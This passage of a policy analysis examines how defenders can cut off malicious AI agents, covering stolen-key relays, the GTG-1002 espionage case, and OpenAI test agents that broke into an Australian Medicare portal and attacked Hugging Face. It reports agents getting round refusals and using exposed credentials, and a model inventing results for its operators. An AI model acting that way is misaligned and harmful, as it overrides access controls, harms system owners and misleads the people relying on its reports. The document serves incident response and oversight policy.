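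According to Intel 471, many newcomers have replaced the few hosts that used to dominate the market. This may make little difference to a criminal who needs a server, but it gives investigators more companies to watch. However, a small host may have fewer suppliers to fall back on when it loses one.

The argument that sanctions expose suppliers is stronger, because the Dutch case supports it. WorkTitans could rent space in Dutch data centres, and the EU listing gave FIOD a legal basis for seizing the servers there. The seizure worked because Stark had kept equipment in a country that enforces EU law. The same approach would not have reached the servers that moved to UFO Hosting in Russia, and it might do little against Media Land.

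Better data could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would need to track malicious traffic from each host's address blocks, through every change of name, for perhaps a year before and after a sanctions listing, and compare it with traffic from similar unsanctioned hosts. They would also need to count attacks from all hosts together, as Vu and colleagues did for booters, to see whether customers had just moved elsewhere. Data on prices and outages would show whether the customers who stayed were paying more for worse service.

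Stark would be a good place to start, because police seized its servers almost exactly a year after it was sanctioned. If attacks from its addresses fell only after May 2026, the sanctions had little effect until police used them to seize the servers.

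## Storm-2139 and GTG-1002: foreign users of American AI models

Aeza and Stark stayed online because they could still buy connections. An AI agent on one of their servers may also need an American company's model, which the company can stop providing without anyone's permission. Microsoft and Anthropic have both cut off foreign users this way. In 2024 Microsoft revoked stolen access to its image models and later sued the people responsible. In 2025 Anthropic banned an espionage group's accounts without a court order.

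### Stolen keys

According to Microsoft's May 2025 account, its AI incident team learned in July 2024 that somebody was using a customer's API key to make sexualised images of celebrities. An API key is a secret code that software sends with each request to prove that it may use a service. This key was for Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, including the image generator DALL-E. The team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

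Microsoft calls the network behind this Storm-2139. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a program in which users typed requests, and a relay server that passed these to Microsoft with a stolen key. Some members built and ran these tools and sold access to others. Users made thousands of harmful images, many sexual.

People wrote the requests and decided what to do with the images, so this was human misuse of a model rather than the work of an autonomous agent. But an agent run from abroad could reach the model the same way, and a provider could cut it off the same way.

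The stolen keys also got the group past Microsoft's checks on new customers. Microsoft limited Azure OpenAI to customers who met its criteria, but the keys belonged to customers who already had access, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Identity checks therefore do little against an operator who uses somebody else's account, so the provider has to notice unusual activity on an honest customer's account.

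Microsoft had issued the keys, so it could revoke them itself without knowing who the thieves were or where they lived, and it could give the real customers new ones. According to the complaint, the group used the stolen keys from at least July to September 2024 and would have continued if Microsoft had not invalidated and replaced them.

### The suit in Virginia

Microsoft went to court about three months later. It filed a sealed complaint against ten unnamed defendants on 19 December 2024, in the same federal district in Virginia where it had sued over Waledac. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, it brought the claims familiar from its botnet cases, under the computer fraud, trademark and racketeering laws and for trespass to chattels. It added two that suited stolen access to a hosted model:

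- The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting round technical measures that control access to copyrighted software. Microsoft argued that the stolen keys did this to the software that runs and filters its AI service.
- Tortious interference, under Virginia law, covers deliberately disrupting somebody else's contract. The group had used up credit that Microsoft's customers had paid for.

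Microsoft based its trademark claim on hidden data in the images. Its service attaches a label that identifies each image as AI-generated and names Microsoft. The company argued that people could mistake the abusive images for its own work. The label later helped investigators trace many of the images.

Microsoft also had to explain why a court in Virginia could hear a case against people in Iran or Vietnam. It argued that they had used suppliers there. The group used a .org domain and a .net domain, and the registries for both are in Reston, Virginia. The relay also saved images to a computer in Virginia at an Amazon address. As a fallback, Microsoft argued that the defendants had enough dealings with the United States as a whole.

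The court issued a temporary restraining order and later a preliminary injunction. The order let Microsoft take over one website and redirect its traffic to a sinkhole. The court also granted Microsoft expedited discovery and instructed companies that hosted parts of the operation to preserve evidence.

Much of the software remained available after the seizure. Users ran the image program on their own computers, and public code repositories held versions of the relay software. Someone with a copy and a working key could set up another relay without the website.

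When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, members of the group began arguing about who the ten defendants were. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that some posted personal details and photographs of the company's lawyers, while others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users, but the sender was accusing a rival, so the figure may be exaggerated.

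On 27 February Microsoft filed an amended complaint that named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* reports that Microsoft withheld their names because of criminal investigations. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible prosecution, but kept the right to bring them again.

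In May 2025 Microsoft said it was referring other people to police in the United States and abroad and would keep monitoring the network. As of July 2026, Microsoft's published case history still listed no arrest or judgment for Storm-2139, although it reported arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt in two other cases.

### What the court order added

Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group's ability to sell its service. That may be true of the website, but Microsoft says in its complaint that the misuse of those accounts ended because it revoked the keys, which it did before going to court. It also alleges that the defendants kept communicating as part of the scheme until at least January 2025. If so, the group continued after losing those keys, perhaps by using others.

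The order mainly gave Microsoft information it could not get from its own systems. Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, explained at the time in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the website would help the company identify the people involved, learn how they made money and find more of their infrastructure. Two months later the company had four names. The names matter most for the defendant in Britain, where the police could act on a referral, and probably least for the one in Iran.

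A court order against a relay can also protect companies other than Microsoft. Microsoft can revoke only its own keys, but two of the named defendants had relays that also used several other companies' models. A third had adapted the software for Google's cloud service and had what looked like stolen Google credentials. When a court takes away a relay's domain, users lose access to every model they reached through it, at least until the operator finds a new address.

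The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that the suit was a positive move, but he was unsure whether it would matter in the end. His assessment still seems about right. The suit exposed several of the people involved and made them distrust each other, but Microsoft told the court that they would probably resume once they had more stolen keys.

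### GTG-1002

The second case did involve agents. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its programming agent, which can write code and run commands. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

The operators had built a framework that connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools and divided each attack into small tasks. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

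Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a way in and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude sometimes sent several requests a second, faster than a person could have typed them.

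After detecting the operation, Anthropic spent ten days investigating its extent. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. The first accounts presumably lost access before the ten days were over. Anthropic does not say when each ban took effect or how long the operation had been running before it noticed, so it is unclear how quickly the bans protected the victims.

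Banning accounts one by one alerts the operator, who can then move his work to accounts the provider has not found yet. The police avoided this problem with Emotet by waiting until they could take all the servers on one day. If Anthropic had waited too, it would have had to let Claude keep attacking the victims while it looked for the remaining accounts. When an agent is already inside somebody's network, the provider should usually ban the accounts it knows about and keep looking for the rest.

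Anthropic could stop GTG-1002 from using Claude without China's permission or a court order, because the model ran on computers Anthropic controlled. Microsoft had needed both a court order and a monitor to act against Nickel, another Chinese espionage group, because other companies administered the group's domains. GTG-1002's victims were in several countries, but Anthropic did not need to ask their governments either.

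### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports, but did not publish the evidence. Anthropic's report also leaves out the internet addresses and malware samples that security companies often publish to help others look for the same intruders. Some outside researchers were sceptical for this reason. Anthropic may have wanted to protect its sources or the victims, but readers cannot check most of its account.

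The 80–90% figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic derived it from the number and speed of requests and from patterns of activity, but did not explain how it counted a unit of work. In the example above, the person's share of the working time would be between 1% and 14%. Neither figure seems to include the effort of building the framework, which was probably considerable and could be reused by the operators.

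Claude was also less reliable than the headline figure suggests. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. They used mostly free, well-known tools, and only a few of the roughly 30 attacks are known to have succeeded. A skilled team could probably have carried those out without Claude, though more slowly.

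Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model as powerful, and it recommends AI for cyber defence in the same report. But it gains little by admitting that spies fooled its model and that the model invented results. The broad account is believable, but the exact percentage and the attribution deserve more caution.

Anthropic could close the accounts whether the customers were Chinese spies or ordinary criminals, and whether Claude was doing half the work or nearly all of it, so neither doubt matters much to whether the bans worked. The more important gap in the evidence is that nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed that the attacks stopped.

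### What a ban leaves in place

Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams. In one case, Claude had created a user account on a victim's system that the intruders could use to return. Even after Anthropic bans the intruders, the victim has to find and close that account and change any stolen passwords, so Anthropic's warnings to the affected organisations may have mattered as much as its bans.

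The operators also kept their tools, their framework and the data they had stolen. Claude had written detailed notes on each attack, including the weaknesses and passwords it had found, so that work could resume after an interruption. If the operators had saved these notes elsewhere, they could have given them to another company's model or to one they ran themselves. They would have had to adapt the framework, and the new model might have been worse at the work or more likely to refuse. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so it cannot tell whether the operators tried this.

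A ban can still slow attackers down. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rewrote it if so. Without a capable model, the group would have to do that work by hand, much more slowly. But a ban would not stop malware already on victims' computers, which can keep running without Claude.

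The same report finds that GTG-1002's methods had spread to every kind of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to individuals, partly because anyone can now download similar frameworks. Banning one group therefore does little to reduce the number of such attacks, much as booter customers found other sites after a takedown. The spread of these methods doesn't mean that GTG-1002 itself returned.

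### How quickly a provider notices

The September 2026 report also describes a case much like Storm-2139, except that the criminals attacked computer systems instead of generating images. They stole a victim's API keys for an AI service and used one for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and probed another company. Revoking a key takes moments, so nearly all of the three weeks must have passed before anyone realised the key needed revoking.

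That is far too slow for these attacks. In another of the report's cases, criminals went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider's ban ten days later may prevent their next intrusion but cannot undo the first.

Providers already ban many accounts. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of the year, or about 63,000 a day. Few of these can have belonged to hackers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) discusses Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Neither number shows how many people stopped, because one person can open many accounts.

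It would be more useful to know how long a banned operator stays away, which Vu and colleagues measured for booters. A single provider can't find this out, because an operator who disappears from its service may have moved to another. Anthropic shares information about its cases with other companies. If providers also compared the accounts they had banned, they could see how often and how soon the same operators reappeared.

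Faster bans would also mean more mistakes. A security company testing a client's defences can look much like GTG-1002, which posed as one. On Azure, Microsoft normally emails a customer whose account shows abuse and lets them explain or fix the problem, unless the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. When an attack is in progress, the provider should suspend the account first and hear the customer's case within a day or two. A restraining order follows the same sequence, but here the company that suspends the account also hears the complaint.

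The victim of an attack will often be the first to notice it. If an agent breaks into a hospital, the hospital may see only a rented server abroad and not know which company's model is directing the attack. It could send the main providers the time of the attack and the names of the computers involved, and ask them to search their records. According to Microsoft's complaint, Azure normally stores requests and results for up to 30 days, but staff may read them only after its systems have flagged them. So a provider would need a rule that lets staff search the records after a credible report from a victim, and the hospital would have to ask before the records expire.

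## OpenAI's agents at Medicare and Hugging Face: a willing operator that did not know

GTG-1002's operators hid from the company whose model they used. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran both the agents and the model, so it could have stopped them without a court order or anyone else's help, and it had good reason to. But OpenAI took almost eight weeks to discover that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June, and the Australian government learned of it only when OpenAI emailed.

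### A question about skin medicines

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers look up totals for Australia's public health insurance, such as spending on a type of treatment. It holds no records of individual patients. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, still had the website on an old system.

OpenAI had asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics. OpenAI uses many such questions in training and testing. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products.

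The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency, and failed. It then tried the Medicare portal, which also refused some of its requests, but the agent found a way around the refusals. It ran commands on the server, read internal files and wrote files of its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

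OpenAI's agents had also visited a crime statistics site in New South Wales and a health reporting system in Victoria. When the government announced the breach on 24 September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said those visits appeared "entirely normal". He probably spoke too soon, because four days later OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had queried the Victorian system with an exposed access key they had found, and had obtained configuration data and logs from the New South Wales site. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the Victorian information was meant to be accessible.

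Nobody has found evidence that the agents read personal records, and Albanese called the direct consequences minor. But OpenAI might have taken just as long to notice if the portal had held patients' files.

### Who knew, and when

On 23 November, at a senator's request, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published on 1 December, gives a detailed timeline based on them. The table adds two dates from other reports to that timeline and uses Australian eastern time. Most accounts date the breach to 18 June, the date in California at the time.

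| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency | 88 |
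| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator have been told | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI knew about the breach for 29 days before it sent the email. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and apologised. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

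The extra month did not produce an accurate account. In its email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By 28 September, when it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model had retrieved some. A two-line warning in mid-August would have been more useful, because the government server still had the flaw, and OpenAI knew about it for 29 days before the server's owner did.

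Nobody else is known to have used the flaw, but that may have been luck. Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs and cyber security, said in November that AI had cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026). If he is even roughly right, a month is a long time to leave a flaw open. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that officials took the portal offline after discovering the flaw.

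OpenAI also chose a poor address, an inbox where members of the public can report security problems. It plainly could have reached somebody senior, since Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month.

The government lost time as well. Services Australia's security operations centre runs around the clock, but its staff checked that inbox only once a day, so the email went unread for almost 36 hours. They then spent four days confirming the flaw before telling the Signals Directorate. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency did not ask for details until twelve days after receiving it. By then, staff in Canberra were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready.

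Nobody stopped the agent at the Medicare portal. It was apparently there for about an hour and had finished long before anyone noticed.

### Hugging Face noticed the attack but not who was behind it

OpenAI might never have looked for the Medicare breach without a larger incident three weeks later. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part in the attack.

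Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents had carried it out. On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own and moved to contain them, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

The attack had already ended a week before OpenAI connected it to its agents, so OpenAI cannot have stopped it by knowingly switching them off. The dates don't show whether Hugging Face's staff shut the agents out or the agents stopped for some other reason, such as the end of the test. OpenAI's containment on 20 July came too late to interrupt this attack, though it could prevent further ones.

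The hard part of stopping the agents was attribution, or working out who was running them. If Hugging Face had known it was OpenAI, it could have asked the company to stop. Both companies are American, and OpenAI had no wish to attack anyone, so a phone call on 11 July might have been enough, without a court order.

Attribution matters less in a botnet takedown, because investigators can trace the malware on victims' computers to the command servers, whoever runs them. An agent may leave no malware, and the victim may see only a series of requests. The address those requests come from can also be misleading. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents used other companies' browsing and download services, so the institute's records may well point to those companies instead of OpenAI.

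The Budapest Convention's 24-hour police contacts would not have solved this either. An Australian officer could have asked an American colleague for help that night, but neither would have known to ask OpenAI.

AI companies could make their test agents easier to trace by having them identify themselves in each web request, as search engines' crawlers usually do, and by giving a phone number for someone who can halt a test at any hour. Services Australia or Hugging Face could then have called that number. An agent that is already ignoring refusals might stop identifying itself, and the identification might be lost when requests go through another company's service, so the AI company should also keep its own record of the outside addresses its agents contact. With that record, OpenAI could have answered a question from Hugging Face in minutes rather than days.

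A label helps only if the victim notices something wrong. Hugging Face noticed hundreds of agents attacking over three days, but Services Australia missed a single agent that arrived like any other researcher and left within about an hour. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Albanese said the government would also investigate why its own systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

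OpenAI found the Medicare breach because Hugging Face had detected a different one. After July, OpenAI began to search its old training and test runs for similar behaviour, and it found the Australian activity among billions of runs. It discovered the breach 54 days after it happened. For the first 31 of those days, OpenAI did not know it had anything to look for, so the search took at most 23 days.

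OpenAI has since extended the search back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By the October hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors.

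### Whether anyone broke the law

The Associated Press, as relayed by the news site Arab48, reported that it was unclear whether the agent had broken Australian law by accessing the Medicare data. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent did so "without breaking any current law", but this claim is stronger than the evidence, and the article is a repost compiled partly with AI from other reports. In November a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

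ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* points out that Australia has a law against breaking into computers. In September, Marles said the incident "definitely" raised the question of whether OpenAI had broken it. Proving intent may be difficult. If an offence requires someone who knew the access was unauthorised, prosecutors would struggle to find such a person, because OpenAI did not know about the access until August. Burke seemed to have this in mind when he said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

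The claim that the police opened no investigation is somewhat better supported, though it also comes from Head Topics. The Australian Federal Police reportedly told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not started one because nobody had formally reported a crime. That is an odd reason, since the victim was a government agency and the government could have made the report itself. The government had ordered a forensic rather than criminal investigation of the affected systems, with help from the Signals Directorate.

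So the lack of a police investigation is little evidence either way on whether OpenAI committed an offence. An investigation could not have helped stop the agent, which had finished three months before the government heard of it.

### What Australia has accepted, and what it only plans

On the day it announced the breach, the government ordered a rapid review of how it handles such incidents. In the *Terms of Reference*, the prime minister's department asked for advice on what AI companies should have to report and whether existing offences were adequate. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them.

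Accepting them did not create any new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The ones that matter most for AI companies ask officials to consider or explore something. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three of these:

- Recommendation 3 asks the government to consider making companies report, within a deadline, when a model misbehaves or an agent causes a cyber incident.
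- Recommendation 4 asks it to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports, including of near misses. One option is to protect developers who come forward, along the lines of existing Australian limits on how officials may use such disclosures.
- Recommendation 8 asks officials to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of regulation. They should also consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent.

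Ministers have gone further than the review on reporting. They promised compulsory safety rules, including rapid reporting of incidents, for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Companies would also have to maintain security controls throughout development and let outsiders evaluate their models. A new regulator would enforce these rules with "significant penalties", according to iTnews. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Ministers did not list a duty to switch an agent off when the regulator demands it, though the bill could still add one.

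For now, companies decide whether to notify anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*. Such a duty is easier to support while nobody has set the deadline or the penalty.

The review also addressed the government's own failures. It recommended stronger basic defences and fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Agencies are also to get clearer instructions on when to escalate an incident. Separately, the Home Affairs department has ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027. Marles said the review had found the country's cyber protections to be "really good". The full report is unpublished, and that finding is hard to reconcile with a breach that the government did not detect.

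### What a duty to report would have changed

A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email more than any other part of the delay. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from 12 August, the notice would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If it had also gone straight to the Signals Directorate, the directorate would have learned of the breach after 57 days instead of 88.

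With those 31 days, Services Australia could have closed the flaw a month sooner. The reporting period should start when staff first have good reason to think that an agent has entered somebody else's system. If it started only once the company had confirmed the facts, OpenAI could have spent the same four weeks "validating and investigating", as it described the delay, and still met the deadline. The company should be free to correct its report later without penalty.

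A proper address would have avoided the day and a half the email sat unread. It might also have saved some of the nine days it took to reach the prime minister's office, though officials still need instructions on what to do with a report. No rule for AI companies would have made Services Australia reply to OpenAI sooner.

Neither change would have shortened the longest delay, the first 54 days, when OpenAI had nothing to report because it did not know about the incident. Those days made up almost two-thirds of the time before the email. A duty to report would have helped even less in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

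A duty to report only what a company knows could even discourage companies from looking, because a company that searches billions of old runs will find embarrassing things that it then has to report. The protections in Recommendation 4 are meant to reduce this problem. But the offence proposed in Recommendation 8 gives a company a reason to keep quiet about what it finds, as well as a reason to monitor its agents, since monitoring is an obvious reasonable step. The government would have to make clear that an early report counts in the company's favour.

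The better remedy for the 54 days is a duty to monitor agents while they run, which the planned rules on security controls could include. OpenAI's August search used records of past runs, so the company presumably had the evidence of the Medicare breach on the first day. An automated monitor could reasonably flag an agent that is refused access and then starts running commands on the same server. Pausing the run at that point might have stopped the agent during the break-in. OpenAI has promised more monitoring during training, but outsiders will need the independent evaluations to know how well it works.

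Earlier detection might also have helped Hugging Face, where the attack began 22 days after the Medicare breach. If OpenAI had noticed in June that one of its agents was ignoring refusals on a government website, it would have had three weeks to tighten its tests. That might not have prevented the attack, because the agents at Hugging Face were doing a different kind of task, but OpenAI would have had a clear warning. This is a good argument for including near misses in a reporting scheme.

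Regulators could not read a report on every refused request, though. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents' attempts to get past access controls failed, and the data they downloaded appear to have been public. Companies could report failed attempts like these in a monthly summary. They should report immediately when an agent runs commands on somebody else's computer, obtains non-public data or uses credentials that nobody gave it.

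The duty would also depend on the company wanting to do business in Australia. OpenAI does, and its chief strategy officer flew to Sydney to apologise. If a small foreign developer with no Australian customers broke into the same portal by accident, it would have much less reason to tell anyone.

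## Which powers reach which part of an AI agent

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it knew they were its own. If an operator abroad refuses to stop an agent or can't be found, someone else has to cut off something the agent needs. The table gives a precedent for each part that outsiders might reach. It leaves out the software that runs the agent's tools, because the operator can keep a copy anywhere. It adds the domain name, a common target in botnet cases.

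| Part | Who can cut it | By what means | Precedent | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Model provider | Closing the account under its terms of use | Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts | A self-hosted model or another provider |
| Computer | Host, or police where the server is | Ending the rental, a court order or seizure | Dutch investigators seized 800 servers linked to Stark | A host that refuses in a country that tolerates it; spare servers |
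| Domain | Registry or registrar | A court order or the registry's own terms | Microsoft's cases from Waledac to Amadey | An agent that needs no domain; a new name |
| Accounts and credentials | The company that issued them, or the victim | Suspending accounts, changing passwords and keys | Microsoft replaced the keys that Storm-2139 had stolen | More stolen credentials |
| Network | Upstream carrier, or any network that receives the traffic | Ending the contract, filtering addresses | Two carriers disconnected McColo | Another carrier; new addresses |
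| Money | Payment firms, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | Freezing funds under sanctions or in a criminal case | Operation Endgame flagged €41 million in cryptocurrency | Cheap or free services; payments that no company handles |

Domain seizures would probably help least against AI agents, although they are the measure defenders have practised most. An agent already runs on the operator's server and contacts its model and targets from there, so it doesn't need to find a command server as an infected machine does. A seizure matters only if the agent depends on a domain name, for instance for a fake login page. The parts of Microsoft's botnet cases that dealt with server addresses are therefore better precedents than the seizures of .com names.

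Closing a model account reaches furthest, because the provider can do it to a customer in any country without a court order. Botnet defenders had no equivalent, because no legitimate company supplied the commands. Freezing money is much slower, because a server that is already paid for keeps running until the rental ends. MaxiDed's customers typically rented servers for one to three months.

Most of the fast measures rely on contracts. A provider, host or carrier can stop serving a customer within minutes of deciding to, wherever the customer lives. Courts and police can force an unwilling company to act, but only if they have authority over the company or its machines.

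### A rented server and an American model

Suppose a hospital in Belgium notices somebody copying patient files through a doctor's account. The requests come from an AI agent running on a rented server in the Netherlands. The agent calls an American company's model for every step, and its operator lives in a country that ignores Belgian requests for help.

The hospital locks the doctor's account and blocks the server's address, which interrupts the copying within minutes. It then sends the Dutch host the address, the times of the attack and a few lines from its logs. An ordinary host can suspend the server that morning. The host should keep the disk, which may show what the agent took and which other passwords it holds. The host's traffic records may also show which model provider the server was contacting. The hospital sends that provider the times and the names of the computers under attack,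 so that its staff can find and suspend the account the agent uses.

If the host is slow to reply, the hospital can ask the main providers directly to search their records. If a provider insists on a legal demand, a Belgian prosecutor may be able to order it to hand over the customer's details under the EU's e-evidence regulation. Dutch police can seize the server, and none of these steps requires help from the operator's government.

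Suspending the server alone would probably not be enough, because the operator can quickly restart such an agent elsewhere. Suspending the model account stops the agent until he finds another model that can do the work, which may give the hospital time to secure its systems.

### A self-hosted model at a bulletproof host

Now suppose the operator has downloaded a model and runs it on processors he rents from a bulletproof host. The hospital can still lock the account and block the address, but there is no model provider to call and the host doesn't reply. The agent uses no domain and the operator pays in cryptocurrency, so the remaining targets are the computer and its connection.

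Investigators then have to find out who owns the processors. CISA reported that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell capacity from legitimate providers. If the machines belong to a company in Frankfurt, the company can end the lease as soon as it is shown the evidence, and German police could use the powers parliament approved in November 2026. Tracing the lease takes the longest. In the Stark case, the Dutch raid came almost a year after the EU sanctioned the host.

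If the host owns its data centre in St Petersburg, foreign police cannot seize the servers. Foreign carriers can refuse the host's traffic, as McColo's carriers did, but a Russian carrier may keep it connected. Foreign governments can sanction the host, though sanctions did not take Aeza offline. The hospital can protect itself, and other hospitals can block the same addresses, but the agent keeps running and looks for easier targets. None of the precedents shows how to stop such an agent if the host's government won't help.

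### One part, or all of them

An agent stops if it loses even one part that its operator cannot replace in time. In the Dutch version of the example, the model account may be such a part. If it is, and defenders close it in time with probability 0.8, the agent stops with the same probability, however many servers the operator has rented.

Interchangeable parts are much harder. Suppose the operator of the self-hosted model has it running at three hosts, and any one of them can carry on the attack. Defenders then have to cut all three. If each cut succeeds in time with probability 0.8, and the three are independent, the probability of cutting them all is

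0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about 0.51. With five hosts it falls to 0.33 and with ten to 0.11. To have a 90% chance against three hosts, defenders would need a probability of about 0.97 for each.

However, the cuts are unlikely to be independent. If all three hosts depend on one carrier and the defenders plan to persuade it to cut them off, the cuts succeed or fail together, and the probability of cutting off all three is 0.8. In the worst case, no two cuts fail together. Some host then survives with probability 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the probability of cutting off all three is only 0.4. The probability therefore lies between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on how the cuts are related.

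Defenders can improve their chances by acting everywhere at once, as the police did against Emotet. Looking for something several hosts share, such as a carrier or the owner of the processors, may also be a better use of limited time than pursuing each host separately.

Defenders also improve their chances by attacking different kinds of part at once. If an agent needs both its model account and at least one of three servers, defenders can stop it by closing the account or by cutting off all three servers. With the same figures and independent attempts, the probability that both efforts fail is 0.2 × 0.488, or about 0.10. The chance of stopping the agent is therefore about 0.90, compared with 0.80 for closing the account alone.

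Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI agents, but the TrickBot case shows how demanding the requirement can be. Microsoft and its partners disabled 120 of TrickBot's 128 servers, or 94%, and the botnet survived.

### Where agents differ from botnets

Cutting off the operator's commands stops much of what a botnet does, because infected machines wait for those commands. StealC even shuts down if it cannot reach its server. An AI agent already has its goal when it starts, so it can continue after losing contact with the operator. To stop it, defenders have to cut its access to the model or switch off the computer it runs on. The botnet analogy holds quite well for an agent that calls a provider, because the agent depends on the model's replies as a botnet depends on commands, but it mostly fails for an agent that uses a self-hosted model.

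Some malware may not need a remote model either. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes small AI models that attackers could install on a victim's computer to make decisions without outside guidance. It adds that Google has reported early versions. Closing an account or seizing a server would not remove these models. Defenders would have to clean each computer, as the FBI did with PlugX, and would again have to decide whose permission they needed for computers abroad.

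An agent's computing needs give defenders an advantage they never had over botnets. A botnet's command server can run on almost any computer, but a model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so the operator needs at least 13 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it. A version compressed to a quarter of that size would still need four. Fewer hosts offer this hardware than offer ordinary servers, and those hosts have expensive equipment to lose. The advantage shrinks as small models improve, and it disappears if a small model is good enough for the attack.

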